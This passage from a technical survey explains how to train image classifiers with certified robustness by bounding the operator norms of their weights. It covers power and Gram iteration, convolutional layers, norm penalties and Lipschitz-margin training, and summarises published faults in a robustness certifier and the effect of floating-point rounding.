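# Training certifiably robust networks by minimising the operator norms of their weights

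## Adversarial examples, weight norms and certificates

A neural network that classifies images takes in a list of pixel values, computes one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. For most trained networks, anyone who knows the weights can compute a change to the image that is too faint for a person to notice but changes the prediction. The altered image is called an adversarial example. A certifiably robust network gives a prediction along with a number, called the certified radius, and a proof that no change to the input smaller than that number can alter the prediction.

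One family of these proofs uses the network's weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and the operator norm of that matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. The product of these norms over all layers limits how much the scores can change for a given change in the input. If training keeps this product small compared with the gap between the two highest class scores, certifying a prediction takes hardly more computation than making it.

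### Attacks and proofs

Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by solving a minimisation problem for the perturbation, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The perturbations take little computation to find but, unless they are large, almost never arise by chance. A classifier can therefore do well on noisy images and still fail on deliberately altered ones.

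Most work on weight norms measures the size of a perturbation by Euclidean distance, which is the length of the difference between the original and perturbed images when each is written as a long vector. The inputs within distance ε of an image x form a ball of radius ε around x. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) follows earlier papers in using ε = 36/255, about 0.14, on pixel values from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that length could change a single colour value by 36 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a step each.

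A classifier is ε-robust at x if it makes the same prediction at every point in the ball of radius ε around x. No useful classifier is ε-robust everywhere, because any classifier that predicts more than one class has a decision boundary, and a very small perturbation can change the prediction for inputs next to that boundary. A realistic goal is robustness at most of the inputs that occur in practice.

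The obvious way to check whether a classifier is robust at an input is to attack it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, repeatedly takes a step in the direction that raises the classification loss fastest, and pulls the result back into the ball if it has left it. If PGD finds a misclassified point, the classifier is not robust at that input, but finding none is only weak evidence of robustness, because a better search might have succeeded. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, recall that Athalye and colleagues found serious weaknesses in many of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018 soon after the acceptances were announced. The researchers who proposed those defences had tested them only against the attacks they had thought of.

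Adversarial training, the best-known defence, trains the network on perturbed inputs that an attack has found. It often improves robustness considerably but gives no guarantee, since the attack only approximates the worst point in the ball. Randomised smoothing classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. Its guarantee holds with high probability, but it requires running the network many times per input. Exact verification encodes the network as a system of constraints and solves it. This can determine exactly whether the network is robust at an input, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks and takes too much computation for large models. Bounds based on weight norms give a deterministic guarantee from one run of the network, but they are loose, and training must give up some accuracy to make them useful.

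Brau and colleagues point out that a classifier can be robust or easy to certify without being both. Heavy data augmentation may make a network hard to fool without providing a way to prove it. A linear classifier can always be certified, because there is a simple formula for an input's distance to the decision boundary, but the certified radii are tiny if the inputs lie close to that boundary.

### Operator norms and Lipschitz constants

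Take a layer that maps an input vector x to Wx + b, with W a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants called the bias. The operator norm of W is

‖W‖ = the maximum of ‖Wv‖ / ‖v‖ over all vectors v other than zero.

A 2×2 matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second multiplies the length of any vector by a factor between 1/2 and 3. The factor is 3 for vectors along the first axis, so the operator norm is 3. When input and output lengths are both Euclidean, the operator norm is called the spectral norm and equals the largest singular value of the matrix. The matrix maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid (possibly a flattened one), and the spectral norm is half the length of the ellipsoid's longest axis.

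The Lipschitz constant extends the idea to functions that are not linear. For a function f it is the smallest L such that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

This means that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. For a smooth function of one variable, L is the steepest slope on its graph. Subtracting the outputs of the layer Wx + b at x and x′ cancels the bias and leaves W(x − x′), so the layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly ‖W‖, as *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) sets out. Convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across the whole image, are also linear maps and have an operator norm in the same sense, though finding it takes more care.

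Activation functions sit between the linear layers. Without them, the whole network would be equivalent to a single matrix. The most common is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 because it acts on each coordinate separately and never moves two values further apart. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that the constant is 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for the softmax, where earlier papers had put both at 1. A certificate computed with an overestimated constant is still valid, but smaller than it needs to be.

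Many certifiably robust networks use MaxMin instead of ReLU. MaxMin (called MinMax in some papers) groups the values in a layer into pairs and sorts each pair, larger value first. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) describes it as the special case, with groups of two, of GroupSort, which sorts groups of any chosen size. GroupSort comes from *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018), which observes that sorting only rearranges values, so its matrix of derivatives is a permutation matrix and leaves lengths unchanged. For example, MaxMin turns the pair (−2, 5) into (5, −2), keeping its length of about 5.4, while ReLU turns it into (0, 5), which has length 5. Both activations have Lipschitz constant 1, but the length lost under ReLU matters when the weights have to stay small.

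### From single layers to the whole network

Suppose a network applies a function f with Lipschitz constant L₁, then a function g with Lipschitz constant L₂. If two inputs are a distance d apart, f maps them to points at most L₁·d apart. Applying g multiplies that distance by at most L₂, so the network's outputs are at most L₂·L₁·d apart. The product L₂·L₁ is therefore a Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

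Applied to a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_K and activations of constant 1, the rule gives

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

The right-hand side is the norm product. Szegedy and colleagues were the first to bound deep networks this way, multiplying the largest singular values of the layers. Tsuzuku and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of a sum of two functions by L₁ + L₂, where L₁ and L₂ are the constants of the two functions. A residual block adds its input to the output of a few layers, so if those layers have joint constant L₁, the block's constant is at most 1 + L₁. Batch normalisation multiplies each value by a fixed number at test time, and its constant is the largest of these multipliers. The attention layers of transformers, in their usual form, have no finite Lipschitz constant, so this approach cannot bound them.

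The norm product is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and it can be loose. For example, if one matrix triples the first coordinate and divides the second by three, and the next matrix does the reverse, each has norm 3 and the norm product is 9. Applied together, they return every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The bound is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most lines up with the most-stretched output of the layer before it, and the architecture does not guarantee this.

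The bound is the product of the layers' norms, so norms modestly above 1 do little harm in a shallow network but can make the bound too large to be useful in a deep one. Ten layers of norm 2 give a product of 1,024, while ten layers of norm 1.1 give about 2.6.

### The certified radius

The certificate combines the bound L with the network's class scores. Let F(x) be the vector of class scores that the network computes for x before softmax, the function that converts scores to probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it does not change the prediction. The margin is the score of the predicted class y minus the highest score among the other classes.

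Suppose an adversary replaces x with an x′ at most ε away, and let d = F(x′) − F(x) be the resulting change in the score vector. The length of d is at most L·ε, by the definition of L.

For the prediction to change, the score of some rival class j has to catch up with that of y. The gap between the two scores changes by d_y − d_j, which is the inner product of d with a vector that has 1 in place y, −1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2 and d has length at most L·ε, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the gap changes by at most √2·L·ε. The difference of two scores, as a function of the input, therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2·L. In the worst case, the score of y falls by L·ε/√2 and the score of j rises by the same amount. Bounding each entry separately by L·ε would give a looser bound of 2·L·ε, because it ignores the fact that the squares of the two entries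 add up to at most (L·ε)².

The closest rival starts a full margin behind, and every other class at least as far. If the margin exceeds √2·L·ε, none of them can draw level anywhere in the ball. Solving for ε gives

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the result in this form. Brau and colleagues also state it for other measures of distance, where only the factor √2 changes. For example, the factor becomes 2 if one measures both inputs and scores by their largest single change.

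If a network with L = 4 gives three classes the scores (3.0, 1.0, 0.5), the margin is 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 and the certified radius is 2.0 / (1.414 × 4) = 0.354. The input is therefore certified at ε = 0.3. Within that distance the margin can shrink by at most 1.414 × 4 × 0.3 = 1.70, which leaves at least 0.30. At ε = 0.4 the margin could shrink by 2.26, which is more than 2.0, so the certificate fails. There may still be no adversarial example at distance 0.4, because the certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, which may be much further away.

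Doubling every score in the example would double the margin to 4.0, but it would also double the Lipschitz constant L from 4 to 8, so the radius would stay at 0.354. The radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant, so neither measures robustness by itself.

The factor √2 covers the worst possible pair of classes, and using the weights of the last layer can give a tighter bound. If w_y and w_j are the rows of the last weight matrix for classes y and j, and L′ bounds the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer, then the gap between the two classes' scores changes by at most L′·‖w_y − w_j‖ per unit of distance. Tsuzuku and colleagues offer this bound as an alternative and use it in their experiments. It is never worse than √2 times the norm product and is clearly better when the two classes have similar rows.

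The derivation compares x only with points in its own ball, so L only needs to hold there. A global bound is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant over all inputs, while a local bound covers only the ball around one input. The best local bound is never larger than the best global bound and may be far smaller, but it must be computed separately for each input, whereas the global bound is computed once, after training.

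### Three accuracies

Papers on certified training usually report three accuracy figures for each network. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. PGD accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which projected gradient descent finds no misclassified point within distance ε. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Leino and colleagues call certified accuracy verified-robust accuracy (VRA), and Brau and colleagues call it certified robust accuracy (CRA).

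A network's true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which it is both correct and robust. PGD accuracy is an upper limit on this share because the attack may miss errors, and certified accuracy is a lower limit because a loose bound may fail to prove that a robust input is robust. Suppose a network classifies 850 of 1,000 test images correctly, PGD finds an error near 150 of those, and 600 of the remaining 700 have a certificate. Clean accuracy is then 85%, PGD accuracy 70% and certified accuracy 60%, so the true robust accuracy is between 60% and 70%. For each of the 100 images that have no certificate and near which PGD found no error, a stronger attack might find an error or a tighter bound might prove that there is none.

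PGD accuracy and certified accuracy both depend on ε, so neither can be interpreted without it. Leino and colleagues use ε = 0.3 and ε = 1.58 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a score at the first radius is a poor guide to the score at the second.

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog by a wide margin, the certificate guarantees that it will also classify every picture within the radius as a dog. Certified accuracy excludes such errors on a test set, where the true labels are known, but a user with a new photograph has only the certificate. The guarantee also applies only within the radius. Rotating a picture by a few degrees can change so many pixels that the result lies far outside any commonly used radius, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

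### Why ordinary training leaves the bound useless

Any network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite norm product, so the formula can in principle be applied to networks trained without regard to robustness. The certificates would be valid but practically useless. For AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier from 2012, the layer bounds published by Szegedy and colleagues multiply to roughly 800,000, even though the average stretch is only about 5.5 per layer. Leino and colleagues found a global bound of the order of 10⁷ for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, so a certificate at ε = 36/255 requires a margin of about two million. Their training method reduced the bound to the order of ten, which lowers the required margin to about two.

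Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is part of the reason. It falls as the correct class's score pulls ahead of the others, and making the score functions steeper is an easy way to widen that gap. Larger weights therefore increase the margins on the training images, but they also raise the norm product, which the loss does not penalise. The other part of the reason is that the bound itself is loose. Szegedy and colleagues noted that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not show that they exist.

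A sharper estimate of L for a finished network would bring the certified radius closer to the actual distance to the decision boundary, but could not push it past that distance. Ordinary training often leaves the boundary very close to the data, so certifying a large radius requires changing the network. When Tsuzuku and colleagues put the bound into the training loss of a small image classifier, the median certified radius rose from about 0.01 to about 1.

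Training for certificates therefore requires keeping the bound on the Lipschitz constant small and the margins large. These goals conflict. A network that gives every input the same scores has a Lipschitz constant of zero and is perfectly stable, but it cannot classify. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that their own method drifts towards such constant functions if the requested radius is too large. Shrinking the weights is not enough either, because halving the last layer's weights and biases halves both the norm product and every margin, leaving each certified radius unchanged.

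## Computing the norm of a layer

Computing the certified radius involves dividing the margin by the product of the layers' norms, so underestimating a layer's norm makes every certified radius too large. No formula gives the spectral norm except for very small matrices, so software has to approximate it iteratively. A full singular value decomposition would find it almost exactly but takes too long to repeat at every training step. Most training code instead uses power iteration, which only multiplies vectors by W and its transpose Wᵀ.

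### Power iteration

The algorithm looks for the direction that W stretches most:

1. Choose a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Wv. Its length is the current estimate of ‖W‖.
3. Multiply Wv by Wᵀ, rescale the result to length 1, and make it the new v.
4. Return to step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

Each pass multiplies v by WᵀW, which scales the component of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. The component with the largest singular value grows relative to the others, so v turns towards that direction.

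If the matrix W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) and we start from v = (1, 0), then Wv = (3, 4), and its length, 5.00, is the first estimate of the norm. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives (25, 20), which rescales to (0.78, 0.62). W stretches this vector by a factor of 6.67, which is the second estimate. One more pass gives 6.7077, and the true norm is √45, or about 6.7082. Stopping at 5.00 would overstate the certified radius by about a third.

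Convergence is fast here because the singular values, 6.71 and 2.24, are far apart. Each pass shrinks the unwanted component, relative to the wanted one, by a factor of 9, the square of the ratio of the singular values. If the two largest singular values were 6.71 and 6.70, the same reduction would take hundreds of passes.

Power iteration approaches the norm from below, because each estimate is the stretch of one particular vector and cannot exceed the largest stretch. This is unsafe for a certificate, since underestimating the norm makes the certified radius too large. Small errors also compound across layers. If each of ten estimates is 1% too low, the radius comes out about 10% too large. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, add that the method can fail altogether if the starting vector is at right angles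 to the most-stretched direction. In the example, starting from the vector (1, −1), rescaled to length 1, gives an estimate of 2.24 on every pass. The usual stopping rule would accept this estimate because it has stopped changing, and the radius would be three times too large. A random start almost never hits such a direction exactly, but that does not prove the estimate is correct.

### The gradient of the norm

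To train on the norm, an optimiser needs to know how the norm responds to each weight. Let v be the unit vector that W stretches most and u the direction of Wv, also with length 1. Then ‖W‖ = uᵀWv. A small change in W also shifts u and v, but they already maximise this expression, so their shift has no first-order effect. Provided that the largest singular value is not tied with the next, the gradient is

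∂‖W‖ / ∂W = u·vᵀ,

the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢ·vⱼ. Power iteration produces both vectors anyway, so the gradient takes hardly any further computation.

In the example, v = (0.71, 0.71) and u = (0.32, 0.95), and the gradient has rows (0.22, 0.22) and (0.67, 0.67). Subtracting the gradient once from W lowers the largest singular value from 6.71 to 5.71 and leaves the other at 2.24. Weight decay shrinks all weights in proportion, so reaching the same norm that way would have reduced the smaller value to 1.90. A gradient step on the norm reduces only the largest singular value, which sets the bound. Once the two largest singular values are equal, further steps have to lower both, so training evens out the singular values, starting with the largest.

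For the norm product, the gradient with respect to one layer is u·vᵀ times the product of the other layers' norms. If two layers have norms 2 and 10, taking 0.1 off the first lowers the product by 1.0, while taking 0.1 off the second lowers it by only 0.2. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) uses first and second derivatives of the operator norm to model how the bound on a network changes during training.

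### Convolutions

The full matrix of a convolutional layer is too large to write down in practice. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network that Leino and colleagues trained has 864 weights, but it turns 3,072 input values into 32,768 output values. Its matrix therefore has about 100 million entries, nearly all of them zero and the rest copies of those weights.

Power iteration can avoid building the matrix by applying the convolution, without the bias, to an image-sized array v and then applying the transposed convolution, which backpropagation already uses to carry gradients back through the layer. Each pass takes about as much computation as running the layer forwards and backwards on a single image. The result reflects the layer's actual stride and how it handles the image's edges.

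Arranging the 864 weights as a small matrix, with one row per output channel, and taking its norm can underestimate the layer's norm. For example, a blur might replace each pixel of a grey image by the average of the 3×3 patch around it. The kernel, written as a row, has nine entries of 1/9 and norm 1/3. Yet the blur leaves a uniformly grey image unchanged (if the image wraps around at its edges), so the layer's norm is at least 1. The small matrix's norm measures how much one patch can be stretched, but patches overlap, and each pixel contributes to nine of them. For a k×k kernel moved one pixel at a time, the layer's norm can be up to k times that of the reshaped kernel. With wrap-around edges it is never smaller, so using the reshaped kernel's norm can overstate the network's robustness.

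*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2019) shows how to compute the singular values exactly for convolutions with wrap-around edges. Such a convolution turns a wave of one spatial frequency into a wave of the same frequency, changing only how its channels are combined. The Fourier transform of the kernel gives a small matrix for each frequency that describes this change, and the layer's norm is the largest singular value among all these matrices. The CIFAR-10 layer above has 1,024 of them, each of size 32×3. For the blur, each matrix is a single number, equal to 1 at frequency zero and smaller in magnitude elsewhere, so the norm is exactly 1.

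Most networks pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around, so the norm computed with wrapping at the original image size is only an approximation. For a stride of one, computing it on a grid enlarged by the kernel's width gives a valid upper bound, because the wrapped edges never reach the real pixels.

### Gram iteration

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is an easily computed but very loose upper bound on the spectral norm. In the networks that Murray (2026) tested in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, the classical closed-form bounds overestimate each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16, and the product of the norms over layers by a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰.

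*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) introduced Gram iteration, which makes the Frobenius bound tight. The algorithm replaces W by WᵀW, then repeats the operation on each result. Each step squares every singular value, so the spectral norm of W is the 2ⁿ-th root of the spectral norm of the matrix after n steps. The algorithm takes the same root of that matrix's Frobenius norm, which gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of W at every step.

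The Frobenius norm of the example matrix is 7.07. One Gram step lowers the bound to 6.73 and two steps lower it to 6.7083, compared with a true value of 6.7082. The bound converges quickly because repeated squaring increases the ratio of the largest singular value to the smaller ones. For a matrix with 512 rows, twelve steps overestimate the norm by less than 0.1% even in the worst case, where all singular values are equal.

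Each step multiplies two matrices, which takes far more computation than multiplying a matrix by a vector. For convolutional layers, Delattre and colleagues therefore use the structure of wrap-around convolutions to reduce this work. Their bound is differentiable, so it can also be used in training.

### Batch normalisation and skip connections

Leino and colleagues refer to Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2021), *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, for the bounds that extend power iteration to residual networks. Each multiplier in batch normalisation is a learned scale divided by the channel's standard deviation. Multiplying the norm of the preceding layer by the largest absolute multiplier gives a valid bound, but it can be much larger than necessary. Suppose batch normalisation follows the example matrix and multiplies its first output by 2 and its second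 by 0.5. Multiplying the separate norms gives 2 × 6.71 = 13.4. Merging the multipliers into W gives a matrix with rows (6, 0) and (2, 2.5), whose norm is only 6.38.

The norm of W alone is also a poor measure of the layer's steepness, because normalisation divides the outputs of W by their standard deviation. Halving W halves that standard deviation during training, which doubles the multipliers and leaves the layer as steep as before. The bound must therefore include the multipliers.

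For a skip connection, the bound of 1 plus the norm of the bypassed layers is tight only if both paths stretch the same direction and push the output the same way. If the bypassed layers multiply their input by −0.5, for example, the block has norm 0.5, but the bound is 1.5.

### Training and certification

During training, the weights change only slightly from one step to the next, and so does the direction each layer stretches most. Leino and colleagues save the vector v after each training step and start from it at the next, so that a few passes per step suffice. The extra memory is about what the network needs to process one image. (Huang and colleagues, whose 2021 method computes a separate bound for each input, ran an experiment on how to initialise the vector for each one.)

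Leino and colleagues accept that the estimate may be somewhat too low while the weights are changing. During training, a low estimate only makes the loss slightly too lenient. The finished network's robustness depends on its final weights, so they compute the bound used for certification once from those weights, running power iteration to convergence. This is good enough for an experiment, but even a converged value is slightly below the norm, if only in the last digits, and the computation does not rule out a bad starting vector.

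Tobler and colleagues therefore built a certifier that uses Gram iteration. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks proofs about the code, and proved that it certifies a prediction only if the prediction is robust. The program calculates with exact fractions. To keep the numbers manageable, it rescales each Gram matrix and truncates it to 16 decimal places, then adds a bound on the truncation error to the result. It rounds square roots up. The proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms, and it covers fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

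On an MNIST network trained by the method of Leino and colleagues, the verified certifier reached a certified accuracy of 95.40% at ε = 0.3, 0.01 percentage points below the original code. On a CIFAR-10 network, the gap was 0.22 points. So the unproven norms were very nearly right for honestly trained networks. Computing the norms took 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10, after which certifying each prediction took about 8 milliseconds.

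### Faults in a published certifier

Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make Leino and colleagues' certifier certify predictions that are not robust.

One flaw is in the power iteration itself. When the program rescales v, it adds 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless for ordinary weights, but if the weights are so small that the length is below 10⁻⁹, each rescaling shrinks v and the estimated norm is too low. Tobler and colleagues exploited this with an MNIST network that had no robust training. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which does not change the network's predictions. The program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58, a radius at which Leino and colleagues had reached 62.8% with robust training. Attacks found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the test images it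 had certified.

Another fault, unrelated to norms, is in how the program finds the highest-scoring class other than the predicted one. It leaves out every class whose score equals the top score, when it should leave out only the predicted class. If all scores are equal, no other classes remain and the program certifies the prediction at any radius, even though the input lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent, and Tobler and colleagues did so for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks.

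The last fault comes from floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with limited precision and range. When weights are around 10⁻³⁸, the computed Lipschitz constant rounds to zero and the program certifies everything. Tobler and colleagues, who reported the two programming errors to the developers, consider the code adequate for training but recommend a verified certifier for networks in safety-critical use.

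### Rounding in the network itself

Even if the certifier uses exact fractions, its proof does not cover a network that runs in floating point, because that network computes a slightly different function. Murray ran the same three networks in float32 and searched for inputs that the verified certifier had certified but that had a misclassified point inside the certified ball. The search found such inputs for every network, but only at radii between about 4×10⁻⁸ and 2×10⁻⁶. An attack on the certified test images at the standard radii found no misclassified points.

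An adversary who supplies the weights can do much better. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the norms do not depend on the biases. In float32, the large values cause large rounding errors in the output layer's sums, which remain after the bias is cancelled. The network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes led to 204 refuted certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10.

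A larger Lipschitz constant cannot repair this. Rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network that actually runs has no finite Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the constant of the exact network and adds the rounding separately. Let K bound how fast the gap between the predicted class's score and a rival's can change. The new certificate requires

gap > K·ε + E₀ + E₁

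for every rival, where E₀ bounds the rounding error in the gap at the input itself, and E₁ bounds it at any point in the ball. The argument passes from the computed gap to the exact one at the input (losing E₀), moves to another point in the ball (losing K·ε), and passes back to the computed gap there (losing E₁). The bounds on the error grow from layer to layer roughly in proportion to the layers' spectral norms, so small norms help here too.

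Murray also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit floating point and adds a proven bound on its rounding error. Computing the norms for the CIFAR-10 network then takes 19.5 seconds, and the result still cannot fall below the true norm. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for the same three networks under increasingly strict accounting. The last column uses measurements from a 64-bit run of the network to tighten the error bounds.

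| Network and ε | Original code of Leino and colleagues | Exact arithmetic, Tobler and colleagues | Float32 rounding included, Murray | Same, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.41 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.57 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 36.17 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes more from the task than from the size of the network. The worst-case rounding error grows with the norm of the input, and for CIFAR-10 the image norm plus the radius is about 207 times the radius. A network with the same architecture lost only about one point of certified accuracy on handwritten characters, where that ratio is 35. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certifies nothing.

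Murray checked the mathematics with a proof assistant, but the Python program that produced these figures has not been proved correct. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks. Murray expects the theory to extend to zero-padded convolutions once their norms have sound upper bounds, and to batch normalisation and skip connections with one further error term each. The proof does not cover the specialised routines that graphics processors use to combine several operations, which may round differently from the standard rules.

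## Penalties and losses that use the norms

The simplest way to train for small norms is to add a term to the loss that grows with them. Another way is to cap the norms after every optimiser step. Both control only the norms, but the certified radius depends on the margin divided by the product of the norms. Later methods therefore put this product inside the classification loss.

### Explicit norm penalties

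Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, trained networks to minimise

mean classification loss + (λ/2) · (‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² + … + ‖W_K‖²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty adds λ·‖W‖·u·vᵀ to each layer's gradient, with u and v the vectors from power iteration. One pass per training step was accurate enough in their experiments. For convolutional layers they used the norm of the reshaped kernel, which can be lower than the norm of the layer.

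They aimed to improve accuracy on new images and computed no certificates. They argued that weight decay, which shrinks the input in every direction, may destroy information about it. With batches of 4,096 images, a standard convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached 88.5% test accuracy with the spectral penalty, 86.3% with weight decay and 85.8% with neither. With batches of 64, the differences were smaller, and weight decay did slightly better in two of the four settings.

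The sum of squared norms is only loosely related to the norm product. Suppose two successive layers of a ReLU network have norms 2 and 10. Multiplying the weights and biases of the first by 2.24 and dividing the weights of the second by 2.24 leaves the network's function unchanged. Both norms become 4.47 and their product is still 20, but the sum of squares falls from 104 to 40. An optimiser can therefore reduce this penalty without changing the certificates.

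*Parseval Networks* uses a different penalty for each layer,

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix, β sets the strength and the norm is the Frobenius norm. Apart from a constant when W has more columns than rows, the penalty equals β/2 times the sum of (s² − 1)² over the singular values s of W. For the example matrix in the previous section, whose squared singular values are 45 and 5, it comes to (β/2)·(44² + 4²) = 976β. The gradient is 2β·W(WᵀW − I), which needs only matrix products and no power iteration.

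This penalty pulls every singular value towards 1, including those below 1. At its minimum either WᵀW = I or WWᵀ = I, and Luo and colleagues prove that the layer's Lipschitz constant is then exactly 1. If W has at least as many rows as columns, the layer also preserves the length of every input, so signals do not fade as they pass through a deep network. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), Parseval networks also keep the Lipschitz constant below 1 in layers that combine several branches. They had competitive accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and withstood adversarial examples better than ordinary networks. Because this robustness was measured with attacks, it is little evidence of how large the certificates are.

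### Projection after each step

Gouk and colleagues, whose bounds for residual networks came up earlier, limit the norms directly. They choose a cap c, let the optimiser take an ordinary step, and then replace each weight matrix by

W / max(1, ‖W‖/c).

Rescaling leaves a matrix unchanged if its norm is below the cap c, and otherwise shrinks it until its norm equals c. With a cap of 3, the singular values of the example matrix go from 6.71 and 2.24 to 3 and 1. The closest matrix that satisfies the cap has singular values 3 and 2.24, but finding it takes a full singular value decomposition. Rescaling needs only the norm, but it also shrinks singular values that were already below the cap.

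A penalty pushes the norms down however small they already are, while a projection changes the weights only when a norm exceeds the cap. The cap is also easier to interpret than λ, because capping the norm of each of K layers at c limits the product of their norms to at most c^K.

### Why small norms do not ensure large radii

Rescaling the last layer's weights and biases changes the penalty but not any certified radius. Suppose a two-layer network has norms 2 and 2 and gives an input the scores (3.0, 1.0, 0.5), with the first class correct. The table shows the effect of rescaling the last layer. It uses Yoshida and Miyato's penalty with λ = 0.01.

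| Last layer multiplied by | Margin | Norm product | Penalty | Cross-entropy | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 8 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.354 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4 | 0.040 | 0.197 | 0.354 |
| 1/2 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.025 | 0.503 | 0.354 |
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.021 | 0.762 | 0.354 |

Of these four networks, the first has the lowest total loss, but if λ is ten times larger, the second does. The stronger penalty thus selects a network with half the norm product and the same certificates.

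A penalty can still help indirectly. Once it limits the scale of the scores, the network can lower its cross-entropy further only by gaining more margin per unit of norm, which enlarges the radius. But the incentive to do this weakens too early. The network in the second row gives the correct class a probability of 82%, so a larger margin on this input would lower the cross-entropy only a little, even though the input has no certificate at ε = 0.4. Neither term of the objective contains ε or distinguishes inputs with a certificate from those without one.

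In *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about penalising the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The margin divided by √2 times that constant is only a crude lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, so lowering the constant affects the distance less directly than working on the gaps between particular classes.

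Two kinds of loss avoid the scaling problem. One includes the certified radius, in which the scale cancels. The other applies the usual classification loss to the worst-case scores that the bound allows.

### Lipschitz-Margin Training

Tsuzuku and colleagues took the second route in 2018. Their method, Lipschitz-Margin Training, changes an ordinary training step in one place:

1. Compute the class scores of a training image.
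2. Compute the norm product L from the current weights.
3. Add √2·ε·L to every score except that of the true class.
4. Compute cross-entropy on the shifted scores and follow its gradient, including the part that passes through L.

The shifted scores are the worst-case logits. If the true class still has the highest one, its margin exceeds √2·ε·L, which is the condition for a certificate at ε. Correct classification of the worst-case logits is therefore the same thing as a correct, certified prediction. (Leino and colleagues also train on worst-case logits, but they collect the strongest rival's in an extra output.)

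In the example, with L = 4 and ε = 0.3, the shift is 1.70 and the worst-case logits are (3.0, 2.70, 2.20). The true class still has the largest logit, but the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.78.

This loss is at least as high as the cross-entropy at any point in the ball, because no perturbation of length ε can narrow a gap by more than √2·ε·L. Minimising it therefore minimises an upper bound on the worst-case cross-entropy. Brau and colleagues note that adversarial training minimises only a lower bound on that worst case.

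### What the gradient does

Let g_j be the score of the true class minus the score of class j. The loss for one training image is

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(√2·ε·L − g_j)),

where the sum runs over all classes except the true one. Let q_j be the probability that softmax assigns to class j when it is applied to the worst-case logits, and let Q be the sum of these probabilities over the wrong classes. Then

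∂loss/∂L = √2·ε·Q and ∂loss/∂g_j = −q_j.

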